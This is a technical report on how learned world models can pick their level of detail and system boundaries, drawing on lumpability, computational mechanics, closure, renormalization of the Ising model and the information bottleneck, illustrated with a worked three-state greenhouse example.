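# How a Learned World Model Should Choose Its Level of Detail and Its Boundaries

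## Level of detail and boundaries: the basic ideas

A world model is an internal model that predicts what will happen, usually given what an agent does. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a person. A robot that expects a cup to slide when pushed, and to fall once it passes the edge of the table, has a small piece of a world model. Engineers write some world models by hand. This report is about learned ones, in which a training procedure adjusts a system, now usually a neural network, until its predictions or actions are good.

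Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines it simply as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it more broadly as any learned representation that captures something of how an environment is structured or how it changes, and so helps with understanding, predicting or deciding. Under this definition, a video generator can qualify even if its training footage included no record of actions. Zhu also warns against confusing a model's learned internal state with the state of the environment. The internal state summarizes what the agent has seen and done, and need not match the environment's state one to one.

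*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful definition for calculation. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. A world model is then any set of estimates of these probabilities in which every estimate is within some error ε of the true value. The definition has to allow for error because an agent is inside the world it models and typically could not carry a perfect copy of it, as noted in *World model*, a reference article on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason).

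Nobody has to build in a separate component for a system to have a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues considered an agent that can pursue chains of up to n subgoals, and whose chance of success never falls below (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Their procedure offers the agent either-or choices between two incompatible goals. Each choice carries information about which goal is the likelier to succeed, and from enough choices one can compute every transition probability P with an error of at most

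$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a flawless agent (δ = 0) and chains of 51 subgoals, this caps the error at 0.1 for an event of probability one half. For an event of probability 0.01, the cap is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen. An agent whose goals all concern the next step need not have learned a world model at all, so longer-range goals require more accurate models. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments that the agent sees only in part. But Richens and colleagues start from a fixed list of states, so their theorem does not help decide which states to include.

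### Four choices

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) imagine building a simulated world to test a simple robot. One could in principle simulate the quantum dynamics of the whole planet. That model would be too broad, because it would cover regions the robot can never enter, and too detailed, because quantum effects make no difference to a machine that behaves classically. They recommend including only variables that matter for the robot's actions, each in just enough detail to simulate how it changes. This advice is sensible but leaves at least four decisions open.

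Grain means level of detail, and a model's spatial grain determines which states of the world it treats as the same. Lange and Kording (2025) give the example of marbles in *Causality in the human niche*. Anyone who has played billiards can follow one marble hitting another, but when a whole bag spills across the floor, people stop tracking collisions and predict the pile's behavior from aggregates such as its average velocity or total volume.

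Temporal grain is the length of a time step. Someone deciding where to go for lunch thinks about places and routes, and ignores the muscle movements in each stride.

Causal grain concerns which variables count as causes. Lange and Kording give two true accounts of how a vase broke. In the first, the impact concentrated more stress than the material could bear, and cracks spread through countless interacting molecules. In the second, the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. Someone who wants to protect the next vase needs the second account, while a manufacturer trying to make tougher vases needs the first.

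The remaining decision is where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick counts as part of the person holding it for some activities and as part of the outside world for others. Similarly, in a program that learns by trial and error with a neural network, an engineer may place the whole network inside the agent, or only its last few layers and treat the rest as environment. The paper cites a result by Jiang (2019) that important quantities, including the agent's best policy (its rule for picking actions), depend on the chosen boundary.

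### States, groups of states and information

Physicists met these problems long before anyone trained a neural network, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

A microstate is a state in the finest description under consideration. For a jar of gas, it lists the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate is a group of microstates that a description treats as one, such as all the arrangements of molecules that put the gas at 20 °C. A coarse-graining is the many-to-one map that takes each microstate to its macrostate. Temperature comes from a very simple coarse-graining. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, describes temperature as essentially the average kinetic energy of the molecules, with a relative fluctuation of about 1/√N for N molecules. The fluctuation is about ten per cent for a hundred molecules and one part in ten billion for 10²⁰. A single molecule has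 no temperature. Rizi's definition also lets the coarse description use longer time steps than the fine one, so a single map can set both the spatial and the temporal level of detail.

Every coarse-graining is a partition of the microstates, which means it puts each microstate in exactly one group. The number of possible partitions grows quickly with the number of states, from five for three states to 115,975 for ten. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) acknowledges that different physicists may choose different large-scale variables, and different resolutions for them, and so get different macrostates for the same gas. It maintains that this does not make the results subjective, because the answer is objective once a physicist has chosen the question. Shalizi and Moore, who write that "Nature has no preferred questions", hold much the same view in *What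 Is a Macrostate?*

A process is Markov when, given its present state, its past adds no information about its future. Shalizi and Moore give the example of a particle drifting at constant velocity. If the state records only position, the process is not Markov, because predicting the next position also requires the previous one, to work out the velocity. If the state also includes velocity, the process is Markov. The property therefore depends on which variables are recorded, and merging states often destroys it.

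Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes value x with probability p(x), it is

$$H[X] = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

which is the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no distinctions, that one needs on average to specify X. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I[X;Y] = H[X] + H[Y] - H[X,Y]$$

A thermometer reading at one end of a room has high mutual information with the temperature at the other end, and none with the result of a coin toss.

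Shalizi and Moore apply both measures to a cubic centimetre of argon, and their figures show how closely a description's level of detail is tied to its time step. The internal energy of the gas fluctuates slightly, with an entropy of 33.3 bits. Its present value leaves 4.4 bits of uncertainty about its value a millisecond later, so it provides 28.9 bits of information about that later value, or 87 per cent of the entropy. The microstate has an entropy of about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. About half of those bits help predict the microstate one nanosecond later, but practically none help predict it a millisecond later.

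### A greenhouse with a worker inside

A gas is too big for arithmetic by hand, so the rest of the discussion uses a much smaller, invented example, a greenhouse containing a heater and one worker. Someone checks the greenhouse every hour and finds it in one of three states. The table gives the probability of each state an hour later and the long-run share of hours spent in each state.

| State now | a next | b next | c next | Long-run share |
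|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: heater on, worker well | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| b: heater on, worker unwell | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| c: heater off, worker well | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The fourth combination, heater off and worker unwell, never occurs. The process is Markov because the probabilities for the next hour depend only on the present state. The long-run shares stay the same from one hour to the next. For state a, 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.25. With these shares, the greenhouse's state has an entropy of 1.5 bits. To keep the numbers few, the example assumes that nobody acts on the greenhouse from outside.

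These three states are the microstates of the example. Suppose a learned model has room for only one two-valued variable, so it must merge two of the three. Merging b with c would group an unwell worker beside a running heater with a well worker beside a cold one, a grouping that has no everyday name. The other two possible merges give natural descriptions.

The heater description merges a with b and keeps only whether the heater is on or off. The heater is on in 75 per cent of hours, so this variable has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The worker description merges a with c and keeps only whether the worker is well or unwell. Each is true in half of the hours, so this variable has an entropy of 1 bit. Together the two variables determine the exact state, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Their mutual information is therefore 0.81 + 1 − 1.5, or about 0.31 bits, which makes either variable a poor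 substitute for the other. They overlap because the worker is always well when the heater is off but has a two-in-three chance of being unwell when it is on.

Drawing the boundary around the equipment and leaving the worker outside also produces the heater description. In this small case, choosing a level of detail and choosing a boundary can lead to the same description.

Counting bits favours the worker's description, but only because of the particular numbers in this example, so it doesn't settle which of the two a learned model should hold. Forecasting doesn't settle it either, since each description predicts its own next value as well as the full three states would. Requiring only reliable forecasts would favour a description worse than either, one that merges all three states into one and predicts with complete certainty that the greenhouse will be in that state an hour from now. Shalizi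 and Moore raise this trick for physical systems in general only to dismiss it, because the forecast, though never wrong, captures nothing important about the system.

### The rival answers

Researchers have proposed several ways to choose, and they do not always agree on the winner.

- The world's own dynamics fix the level of detail. Shalizi and Moore start from whatever an observer can measure and wants to predict, and refine that description until it is Markov.
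- What matters at a distance should stay. Physicists who use renormalization, a procedure that coarse-grains a system again and again, keep the few quantities that still make a difference at large scales and drop the ones whose influence fades.
- Good variables are those that different minds would share. For Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, the standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which one can recover from any sizeable chunk of it.
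- Cause and effect fix the right variables, so a model should hold the things on which an action has dependable results. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, observe that anyone can warm a glass of water, while changing the momentum of one chosen molecule in it is almost impossible.
- The task decides. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats two models as interchangeable if they give the same value calculations for the policies and value functions that the agent will actually use, whatever else they leave out.
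- No single level is enough. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri argue in *AI in a vat* that no one world model can be best in every respect, and Lange and Kording note that people move between many scales at once.

Researchers disagree about whether a system's boundary is found in the world or chosen by whoever describes the system. Some look for it in the world, often in the form of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside independent of what is outside. Abel and colleagues hold that the choice is up to whoever describes the system, and they mention the Markov blanket as one way among several to draw the boundary. People who agree on a boundary still have to decide which side of it to model. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish predicting observations from actions, predicting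 actions from observations, and predicting the whole exchange, and they show that these tasks generally require different states.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, care about a model's level of detail and boundaries because a goal or a safety check can refer only to what the model represents. If a greenhouse controller's model represents only the heater, the instruction "keep the worker well" refers to nothing in the model. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares an AI that lacks any notion of the variables that human values concern to an AI that has to imitate a text-search program without access to text.

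## The view that the world's dynamics fix the level of detail

One view is that a system's own dynamics determine the right level of detail for modelling it. On this view, a good macrostate has closure, which means that, given the present macrostate, adding the exact microstate would not improve forecasts of future macrostates. Without closure, details that the model discards still affect the quantities it keeps, so its forecasts are worse than they need to be, however much data it is trained on.

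### The lumpability condition

For a Markov process with a short list of states, checking closure takes only addition. Mathematicians call a coarse-graining lumpable if every microstate in a block has the same total probability of moving to each other block. In symbols, for any two microstates x and y in the same block, and for every block B,

$$\sum_{z \in B} P(z \mid x) = \sum_{z \in B} P(z \mid y)$$

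In the greenhouse, the heater description merges a with b. The probability that the heater is still on an hour later is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 from a and 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 from b, so knowing the worker's state doesn't improve a forecast of the heater. The worker description also passes, because it merges a with c, and the probability that the worker is unwell an hour later is 0.3 from both.

Suppose the only instrument is an alarm that stays silent when all is normal (state a) and sounds when something is off (state b or c). The alarm fails the test because the chance of silence an hour later is 0.1 from b but 0.3 from c.

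| Description | States it merges | Chance of leaving the merged block | Lumpable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on or off | a and b | 0.2 from a, 0.2 from b | Yes |
| Worker well or unwell | a and c | 0.3 from a, 0.3 from c | Yes |
| Alarm silent or sounding | b and c | 0.1 from b, 0.3 from c | No |

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) states the same condition in another way. Letting the system evolve and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then evolving the simple description. For the heater, both routes from state a lead to an 80 per cent chance of "on". For the alarm, there is no single rule for how the simple description evolves, because the chance of silence depends on whether the underlying state is b or c. Over the long run b is twice as common as c, which gives an average chance of one in six, but in any particular hour the true figure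 is either 0.1 or 0.3. Only splitting the "sounding" block makes the alarm's partition lumpable, and that brings back all three states.

### Shalizi and Moore on what a macrostate is

Shalizi and Moore build a general account of macrostates on this idea. They ask whether macrostates are facts about physics or reflections of the physicist's ignorance. If entropy were only a matter of ignorance, they argue, an ice cube would melt when someone became ignorant enough about it. They also argue that purely objective macrostates would imply a single correct level of description, yet physicists have well-tested theories of the same fluid at several levels.

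They answer that both are involved. An observer's instruments and interests supply a starting partition of the microstates. If the resulting process is not Markov, the observer has to refine the partition until the past adds no information about the future beyond what the present state gives. Each starting partition has a unique coarsest refinement of this kind, which the observer does not choose.

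For example, the response of a piece of iron to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it earlier, so a description that records only the present field is not Markov. Adding the iron's present magnetization makes the history unnecessary. A description can also record too much. The rod-shaped molecules in some liquid crystals behave identically when flipped end to end, so an observer who records their average direction as an arrow is keeping a distinction that doesn't help with prediction, and should record a line without a head. In an extreme case, such as measuring the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas once a year, nothing is worth keeping because each reading is useless for predicting the next.

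To make "everything that the past could tell" exact, Shalizi and Moore use causal states, which come from a theory called computational mechanics. Take a record of observations and cut it at the present into a history and a future. Two histories belong to the same causal state if and only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$\overleftarrow{s} \sim \overleftarrow{s}' \iff \Pr(\overrightarrow{s} \mid \overleftarrow{s}) = \Pr(\overrightarrow{s} \mid \overleftarrow{s}')$$

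A causal state predicts the future as well as the whole history does, and no coarser grouping of histories can do that. The sequence of causal states is Markov even when the observations are not. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's epsilon-machine, the smallest model that predicts the observations optimally.

The greenhouse alarm's epsilon-machine has infinitely many states because it is built from the alarm's record alone. An observer who could see inside the greenhouse would need only three. When the alarm is silent, the state is certainly a, and the chance of silence in the next hour is 0.5. When the alarm has just begun to sound, the state is b with probability 0.6 and c with probability 0.4, so the chance of silence next is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. After a second hour of sounding, b is a little more likely, because c is the easier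 state to leave, and the chance falls to 0.168. After a third it is 0.165, and it keeps falling towards about 0.163 without ever reaching it. Each additional hour of sounding gives a new prediction and therefore a new causal state, although in practice it would be enough to distinguish the first few.

This complicates the idea of refining a partition of microstates. If the microscopic laws are deterministic and reversible, the present microstate determines what the instruments showed in the past, so grouping histories also groups microstates. In the greenhouse, chance affects each hour's change, and state b can follow one hour of alarm or ten. The present state therefore doesn't determine the alarm's history, and the alarm's causal states group only histories, not microstates.

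### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues use computer software as their example of a self-contained level. When a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the behaviour of individual electrons in the transistors. They ask when a natural system has such a level, and define three kinds of closure. Here, X denotes the microscopic process and Z denotes the coarse one.

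- **Informational closure** concerns prediction. The past of Z gives as much information about the future of Z as the past of X does: $I(\overleftarrow{Z};\overrightarrow{Z}) = I(\overleftarrow{X};\overrightarrow{Z})$.
- **Causal closure** compares two ways of grouping histories. One is the epsilon-machine of Z, which uses only the record of Z. The other, which they call the upsilon-machine, groups the histories of X according to what they imply about the future of Z. Z is causally closed if the two machines have matching states, so that every difference that matters to the future of Z is visible in Z itself.
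- **Computational closure** concerns models. The epsilon-machine of Z is a coarse-graining of the epsilon-machine of X, so one can get the theory of the coarse level by simplifying the theory of the fine one.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. They also prove that both imply computational closure when the coarse-graining depends only on the present state.

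The converse fails, as a system with four states shows. The coarse description calls states 1 and 2 "A" and states 3 and 4 "B". From 1 or 3 the system goes to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 or 4 it goes to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four starting states are equally likely, the sequence of As and Bs is indistinguishable from tosses of a fair coin. The best model of a fair coin has one state, and a one-state model is a coarse-graining of any model, so the description is computationally closed. But it is not informationally closed, because anyone who could see the microstate would predict the next letter with certainty. Computational closure here also depends on the starting probabilities. If an experimenter always prepares the system in state 1, the next letter is always A. Informational closure is more robust because it depends on the transition probabilities, so changing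 the starting probabilities does not break it.

Rosas and colleagues note that their causal states, despite the name, are guaranteed to predict the results of interventions only if X includes everything relevant. Otherwise they are still the best available predictors, but acting on them may not have the expected effect.

A further theorem connects closed levels to the addition test. Under mild conditions, the closed levels of any process correspond to the lumpable groupings of its causal states. One can therefore apply the greenhouse test to a process with a long memory after finding its epsilon-machine. For large systems, estimating that machine from data is the main practical obstacle.

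Where closure holds, a model can leave out a great deal of detail. The Ehrenfest model, a standard toy model of diffusion, has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is chosen at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are in the chamber. With 40 molecules there are about a trillion microstates but only 41 possible counts, and the present count predicts later counts as well as the full microstate would. Rosas and colleagues give a more practical example in simulations of refugee movements. Under certain conditions, a modeller can track the number of people in each place instead of every individual, and the amount of computation then depends mainly on the number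 of places.

### Closure does not pick one grain

Closure is a poor way to choose a description because too many descriptions are closed. There are five ways to partition the greenhouse's three states, and four of them give closed descriptions. The full description is closed because it leaves nothing out, and the single block that merges all three states is closed because it never changes. The heater and worker descriptions are also closed, so closure rules out only the alarm description.

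The greenhouse is no freak in this respect. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, shows how a system can acquire a whole family of closed levels from its symmetries. A symmetry here is a way of swapping states that leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged. If one groups together all the states that a set of symmetries can turn into each other, the grouping is closed. A smaller self-contained set of symmetries gives a finer closed grouping, so a system with many symmetries has closed descriptions at many levels. (The greenhouse has no symmetries and still has several closed levels, so symmetry is only one source of them.)

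Rosas illustrates this with a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns and settles into one that resembles its starting state. He stored the letters G, J and R, each in all four rotations and their mirror images, in a network of 20 × 20 neurons. One closed description tracks only which letter the network is settling into. Another also tracks whether the letter is mirrored. Over 250 time steps, such descriptions predicted their own future states substantially better than random groupings of the same size did. Random groupings are a weak baseline, and the theorem already guarantees closure for exact symmetries, so the experiment is more an illustration than a test. Whether a model of this network should track mirroring depends on what someone wants the model for.

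Some defenders of the view accept that there are many closed levels. Rosas and colleagues treat the whole arrangement, ordered from fine to coarse, as a blueprint of how the system works. They also remove some spurious levels by comparing epsilon-machines instead of partitions. When partitions are compared, pure noise counts as a closed level, since nothing predicts it at any level, and two exact copies of one process count as two levels. But noise has the same one-state machine as the trivial block, and copies have identical machines. This does not help with the greenhouse, where the heater and the worker both stay on the blueprint because they have different two-state machines, neither of which is a simplification of the other. In *Emergence*, a review of the idea across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) likewise uses closure only as the mark of a well-defined level in a world that has many.

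Shalizi and Moore offer something closer to a ranking. They say that a coarse description emerges from a finer one if it is causally complete and more efficient, meaning that a larger share of the information in its present state bears on its future. The energy of their argon sample scored 87 per cent on this measure. The greenhouse's full description has 1.5 bits of entropy, of which about 0.16 bits help predict the next state, an efficiency of 10.5 per cent. The worker description scores 11.9 per cent and the heater description 3.3 per cent. By this standard the worker's health emerges from the microstates. The heater description is less efficient than the full one, a case for which Shalizi and Moore borrow the name "submergence". Efficiency is undefined for the trivial block, which contains no information.

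Ranking descriptions by efficiency improves on closure alone because it separates descriptions that closure cannot. But the ranking depends on how long each variable tends to keep its value. With other numbers, the state of a heater that rarely switches would rank above the health of a worker whose condition varies from hour to hour, even though the worker's health would matter no less. A greenhouse manager therefore can't use efficiency to decide which variable to ask about.

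Shalizi and Moore's main reply is that the dynamics determine the level of detail only after the observer has chosen a question. In the greenhouse, an observer who starts from the heater reading or the worker's health can stop there, but one who starts from the alarm has to keep refining. This rules out the idea that any level of detail is as good as any other, but it leaves the choice of question to the observer. It also doesn't explain why some variables are useful for so many different systems. Shalizi and Moore raise this puzzle about temperature, which works for almost everything, and say that as far as they know nobody has solved it.

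### Starting from a prediction problem

If closure needs an outside choice of what to predict, one can make that choice explicit and derive everything else from it. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) does this for deterministic systems. The modeler chooses an observable, which is a quantity to predict, and a number of time steps to predict it over. Two microstates belong to the same macrostate if they lead to the same sequence of readings over that period. The resulting partition keeps exactly the distinctions the prediction needs.

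Palessandro then asks whether one can list in advance the variables that a system's future descriptions will need. His model is an endless row of bits. The front bit is the observable. At each step a separate part of the system, the context, can select a hidden bit and copy it to the front. Suppose someone wants to predict three steps ahead, and the context will select bit 2, then bit 5, then bit 2 again. The right description consists of the front bit, bit 2 and bit 5. When the context later selects other bits, the right description changes, although the prediction problem stays the same.

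In one version, the context selects bits 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. The description keeps changing, but we know in advance that every bit will eventually be selected. In another version, the context runs all possible computer programs in parallel, a little at a time, giving each program its own number as input, and selects bit n when program n halts. Bit n will therefore matter at some point if and only if program n eventually halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no algorithm can decide, for every bit, whether the description will ever have to include it. This holds even though the rules and the list of candidate variables are completely known and one can compute the right description for any particular moment.

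Undecidability requires an infinite system. In a finite one, the context eventually repeats, and an exhaustive search will find every variable that ever matters. Every model that runs on a real computer is finite, so the theorem doesn't directly limit learned world models. The problem remains in practice, because the search may take more time or memory than anyone has, and a model that had the right variables during training may lack one it needs later. The result also depends heavily on the choice of observable. If Palessandro had chosen a hidden bit, that bit alone would have been enough to predict its own future, since hidden bits never change.

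### Approximate closure

Exact closure is rare outside textbook examples. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) notes that, for any given grouping of states, the lumpable processes form a null set, so transition probabilities picked at random would have zero chance of producing one. The heater description is closed only because two entries in the greenhouse table are exactly 0.2, and changing one to 0.21 would break the closure. A usable theory therefore needs a measure of how far a description is from closure.

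The simplest measure is how badly the lumpability condition fails. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) defines a lumping error for each pair of microstates in a block, and calls a process ε-lumpable if no error exceeds ε. The heater and worker descriptions have an error of 0. For the alarm, the chances of silence from b and c differ by 0.2, so ε is 0.2. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks* (2026) looks for the coarse dynamics that fit best and adds up the squares of the remaining mismatches. This measure suits a modeller who has already chosen an imperfect grouping and wants the best coarse dynamics for it.

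A third measure is the gap between the two sides of the equation for informational closure. The alarm's present value provides 0.074 bits about its value an hour later, and the microstate provides 0.106 bits, so the gap is about 0.03 bits. Using the alarm's whole history barely reduces it.

*Bounding the coarse graining error in hidden Markov dynamics* (2011) derives a limit on the difference between the coarse and the full dynamics from their difference in a single step. The limit holds for all time, so a small error in one step need not grow into a large one over many. Hilder and Sharma (2022), in *Quantitative coarse-graining of Markov chains*, give error bounds for continuous-time processes. Earlier work had relied on time-scale separation, a large gap in speed between a system's fast and slow parts, but their bounds do not assume it.

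None of these measures is enough to choose a description, because the trivial block has zero error on all of them. This problem also arises in practice. Rosas and colleagues mention that automatic searches for nearly lumpable groupings can end at trivial ones, and that other researchers have proposed modified searches to prevent this. Even among nontrivial descriptions, low error does not guarantee good forecasts. The heater reading has no gap, yet it provides only 0.027 bits about its own next value, roughly a third of what the leaky alarm provides about its own.

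## The view from renormalization: keep what matters at a distance

A description is closed if its present state is enough to predict its future. Physicists who use the renormalization group ask instead what still matters at long distances, and they find out by tracking how a system's law changes under repeated coarse-graining. In one version, real-space renormalization, they group neighbouring parts into blocks and replace each block with a single variable, averaging over the detail inside it. They then rewrite the system's law in terms of the block variables and repeat the process with the blocks as the new parts.

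### A row of magnets

The easiest case to work by hand is the one-dimensional Ising model, a long row of tiny magnets, or spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to agree. The probability of an arrangement $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(K\sum_i x_i x_{i+1}\right)$$

where the coupling K is large when the magnets interact strongly or the temperature is low. At K = 1, two neighbours are about 7.4 times as likely to agree as to disagree.

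Now take the spins in pairs and keep only the first of each pair, so that every second spin disappears. Physicists call this decimation. A removed spin had two surviving neighbours, a and b. Averaging over it means adding the weights for its two possible directions, which gives $e^{K(a+b)} + e^{-K(a+b)}$. The sum is 2cosh(2K) if a and b agree and 2 if they disagree, so the removed spin leaves behind a preference for agreement by a factor of cosh(2K). A direct coupling K′ between a and b would favour agreement by a factor of $e^{2K'}$. Setting the two factors equal gives

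$$K' = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\cosh(2K)$$

The new row follows a law of the same form, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. Starting from K = 1, three rounds reduce the coupling to about 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. Neighbouring spins in the final row were eight places apart in the original, and they are only about 1.26 times as likely to agree as to disagree.

A weak magnetic field, unlike the coupling, grows at each step. Suppose a field of strength h pushes every spin slightly towards "up". Each removed spin also tended to point up and made its neighbours more likely to do the same, so the field on the remaining spins has to increase to replace that effect. Each step multiplies h by about 1 + tanh(2K). Starting from K = 1, a field of 0.01 becomes 0.020, 0.037, 0.059 and 0.072, and levels off near 0.074 once the coupling is close to zero.

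Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under repeated coarse-graining, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it does neither. Strictly, these labels apply to small changes near a fixed point, a law that coarse-graining leaves unchanged. The row of spins has a fixed point at K = 0, where the spins do not interact. Near that point, a small coupling is irrelevant and a field is marginal. The row has another fixed point at infinite K, where all the spins point the same way. Near that one, the field is relevant, and so is temperature, because any small departure from perfect order grows.

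Systems with very different details can approach the same fixed point and so behave alike at large scales, which physicists call universality. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (Kline and Palmer, 2021) gives the example of fluid dynamics, where a few parameters account for the large-scale behaviour of many different fluids. This partly answers Shalizi and Moore's puzzle about why some coarse variables are useful for so many systems. If only a few quantities grow, a description that keeps those few will work for every system that shares them.

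### Which variable should stand for a block

Keeping one spin from each block, called decimation, works for a row of spins but not for a two-dimensional grid. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* that decimating a grid immediately produces couplings between distant spins and among many spins together. Taking a majority vote within each block works better. Physicists long relied on intuition to choose such rules.

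In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2017), Koch-Janusz and Ringel proposed a general criterion for choosing the variable H that represents a block V. They put a buffer zone around the block and treat everything beyond the buffer as the environment E. They then choose the H that has the most mutual information with the environment, I(H;E), which is called the real-space mutual information. Adjacent parts share a lot of short-range noise, which H might record if there were no buffer.

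Their algorithm trained a simple neural network to find such variables. It arrived at decimation for the row and majority vote for two-by-two blocks in the grid. In the dimer model, where dominoes cover a grid, it found large-scale variables that look nothing like dominoes.

Lenggenhager and colleagues then proved that this criterion can keep a law simple. If H retains all the information the block had about its environment, the interactions in the coarse law reach no further than those in the original. In a row of blocks, the surroundings to the left and right are independent once H is known, so the coarse law can't contain a term that links them directly. The block was arbitrary, so the same holds everywhere along the row. In more dimensions, a wall of blocks replaces the single block.

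Full retention is hard to achieve, even in the row. At K = 1, with a buffer of one spin on each side, a block of two spins has 0.47 bits of information about its environment. Keeping one spin (decimation) retains 0.36 bits, and a majority vote that settles ties by a coin toss retains 0.35. Neither rule can retain everything, because the left spin has more information about the left side and the right spin about the right. Decimation still gives a law in which only neighbours interact, so full retention is sufficient for a simple law but not necessary. When the coupling is weak, the rules differ more in the share of information they retain. At K = 0.1, decimation retains about half and majority vote about 30 per cent. Lenggenhager and colleagues found at this coupling that rules which retained more information generally produced weaker long-range and many-spin terms, but they had no general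 proof of this for imperfect rules.

Bertoni and Renes (2021), in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information*, dispute the link between distance and simplicity. They show that coarse-graining a block can create new couplings only among the spins on its border. To keep those couplings weak, one should retain information about the border rather than about distant spins. They compared all 65,536 ways of turning a two-by-two block into one spin. By their measure, the best rule was decimation in a hot magnet and a majority vote near the critical temperature, where the magnet begins to order. In a cold magnet, it was a rule that reports the prevailing direction unless all four spins oppose it. The variables that give the simplest law may therefore differ from those that preserve what matters far away, and either set may have to change when conditions change.

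### The information bottleneck

The criterion is a special case of a method from compression theory called the information bottleneck. Someone supplies data V and a second variable E that defines what counts as relevant. The method then compresses V into H by minimizing

$$I(V;H) - \beta\, I(H;E)$$

The first term is a penalty for storing information about V, and β sets how much weight information about E gets against that penalty. If V is a recording of a speech and E is its transcript, a good H keeps the words and drops the tone of voice. When β is small, the penalty for storing anything outweighs the benefit, so H stores nothing. Once β passes a threshold, H stores one feature of V, and it adds others at higher thresholds.

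*Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) connects this kind of relevance to the physicists' kind. It takes E to be the distant surroundings of a block, beyond a very wide buffer, in a system with short-range interactions. The first feature that the best compression keeps is then the most relevant quantity in the renormalization sense. For the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature, this is the magnetization, the net direction of the spins. Numerical solutions for a cylinder three spins around closely matched the predicted threshold.

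This is good evidence that "what matters at a distance" has a definite meaning in physics, but weaker evidence about anything else. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) goes no further than making the formal case for the criterion "at least for critical systems in equilibrium". Mutual information is also hard to estimate in large systems.

The greenhouse is too small for distance in space to matter much, but distance in time can replace it. The worker's health gives about 0.003 bits of information about itself three hours later, and the heater reading only about 0.00005. Nearly all the information the present state carries about the distant future is therefore in the worker's health, and a bottleneck meant to predict that future would track health first. But this result, like Shalizi and Moore's efficiency ranking, depends on how long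 each variable tends to keep its value.

A fact can also be important without affecting anything distant. If the worker faints and recovers within ten minutes, nothing in the greenhouse may be different the next day, but the manager would still want to know. Kline and Palmer point out that the information bottleneck favours long-distance features only if someone chooses a relevance variable that makes it do so. If E is the worker's condition in the next minute, the compression would keep the fainting. This answers the objection but gives up part of the appeal of using distant surroundings, which, as Gordon and colleagues note, is that the system itself, rather than a person, defines what is relevant.

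### Scales inside neural networks

A trained neural network, like a magnet, has too many parts to follow one by one. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, have begun to ask whether renormalization could help. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a research agenda for finding natural scales within a network, ranking its features by how much they matter at each scale, and limiting the effect of ignored detail. They argue that current tools offer no guarantee about what those tools miss. They hope to guarantee that no disturbance confined to the detail left out of a coarse description could change a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount.

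The evidence so far is suggestive. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. When researchers make the autoencoder larger, a feature for "scientist" may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, much as a finer description separates states that a coarser one merges. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, determine the overall composition before the textures, so the noise level works as a scale. Using an artificial data set with a known hierarchy, researchers predicted that adding noise to an image and then removing it changes the kind of thing the image shows once the noise exceeds a critical amount. They confirmed this on real data.

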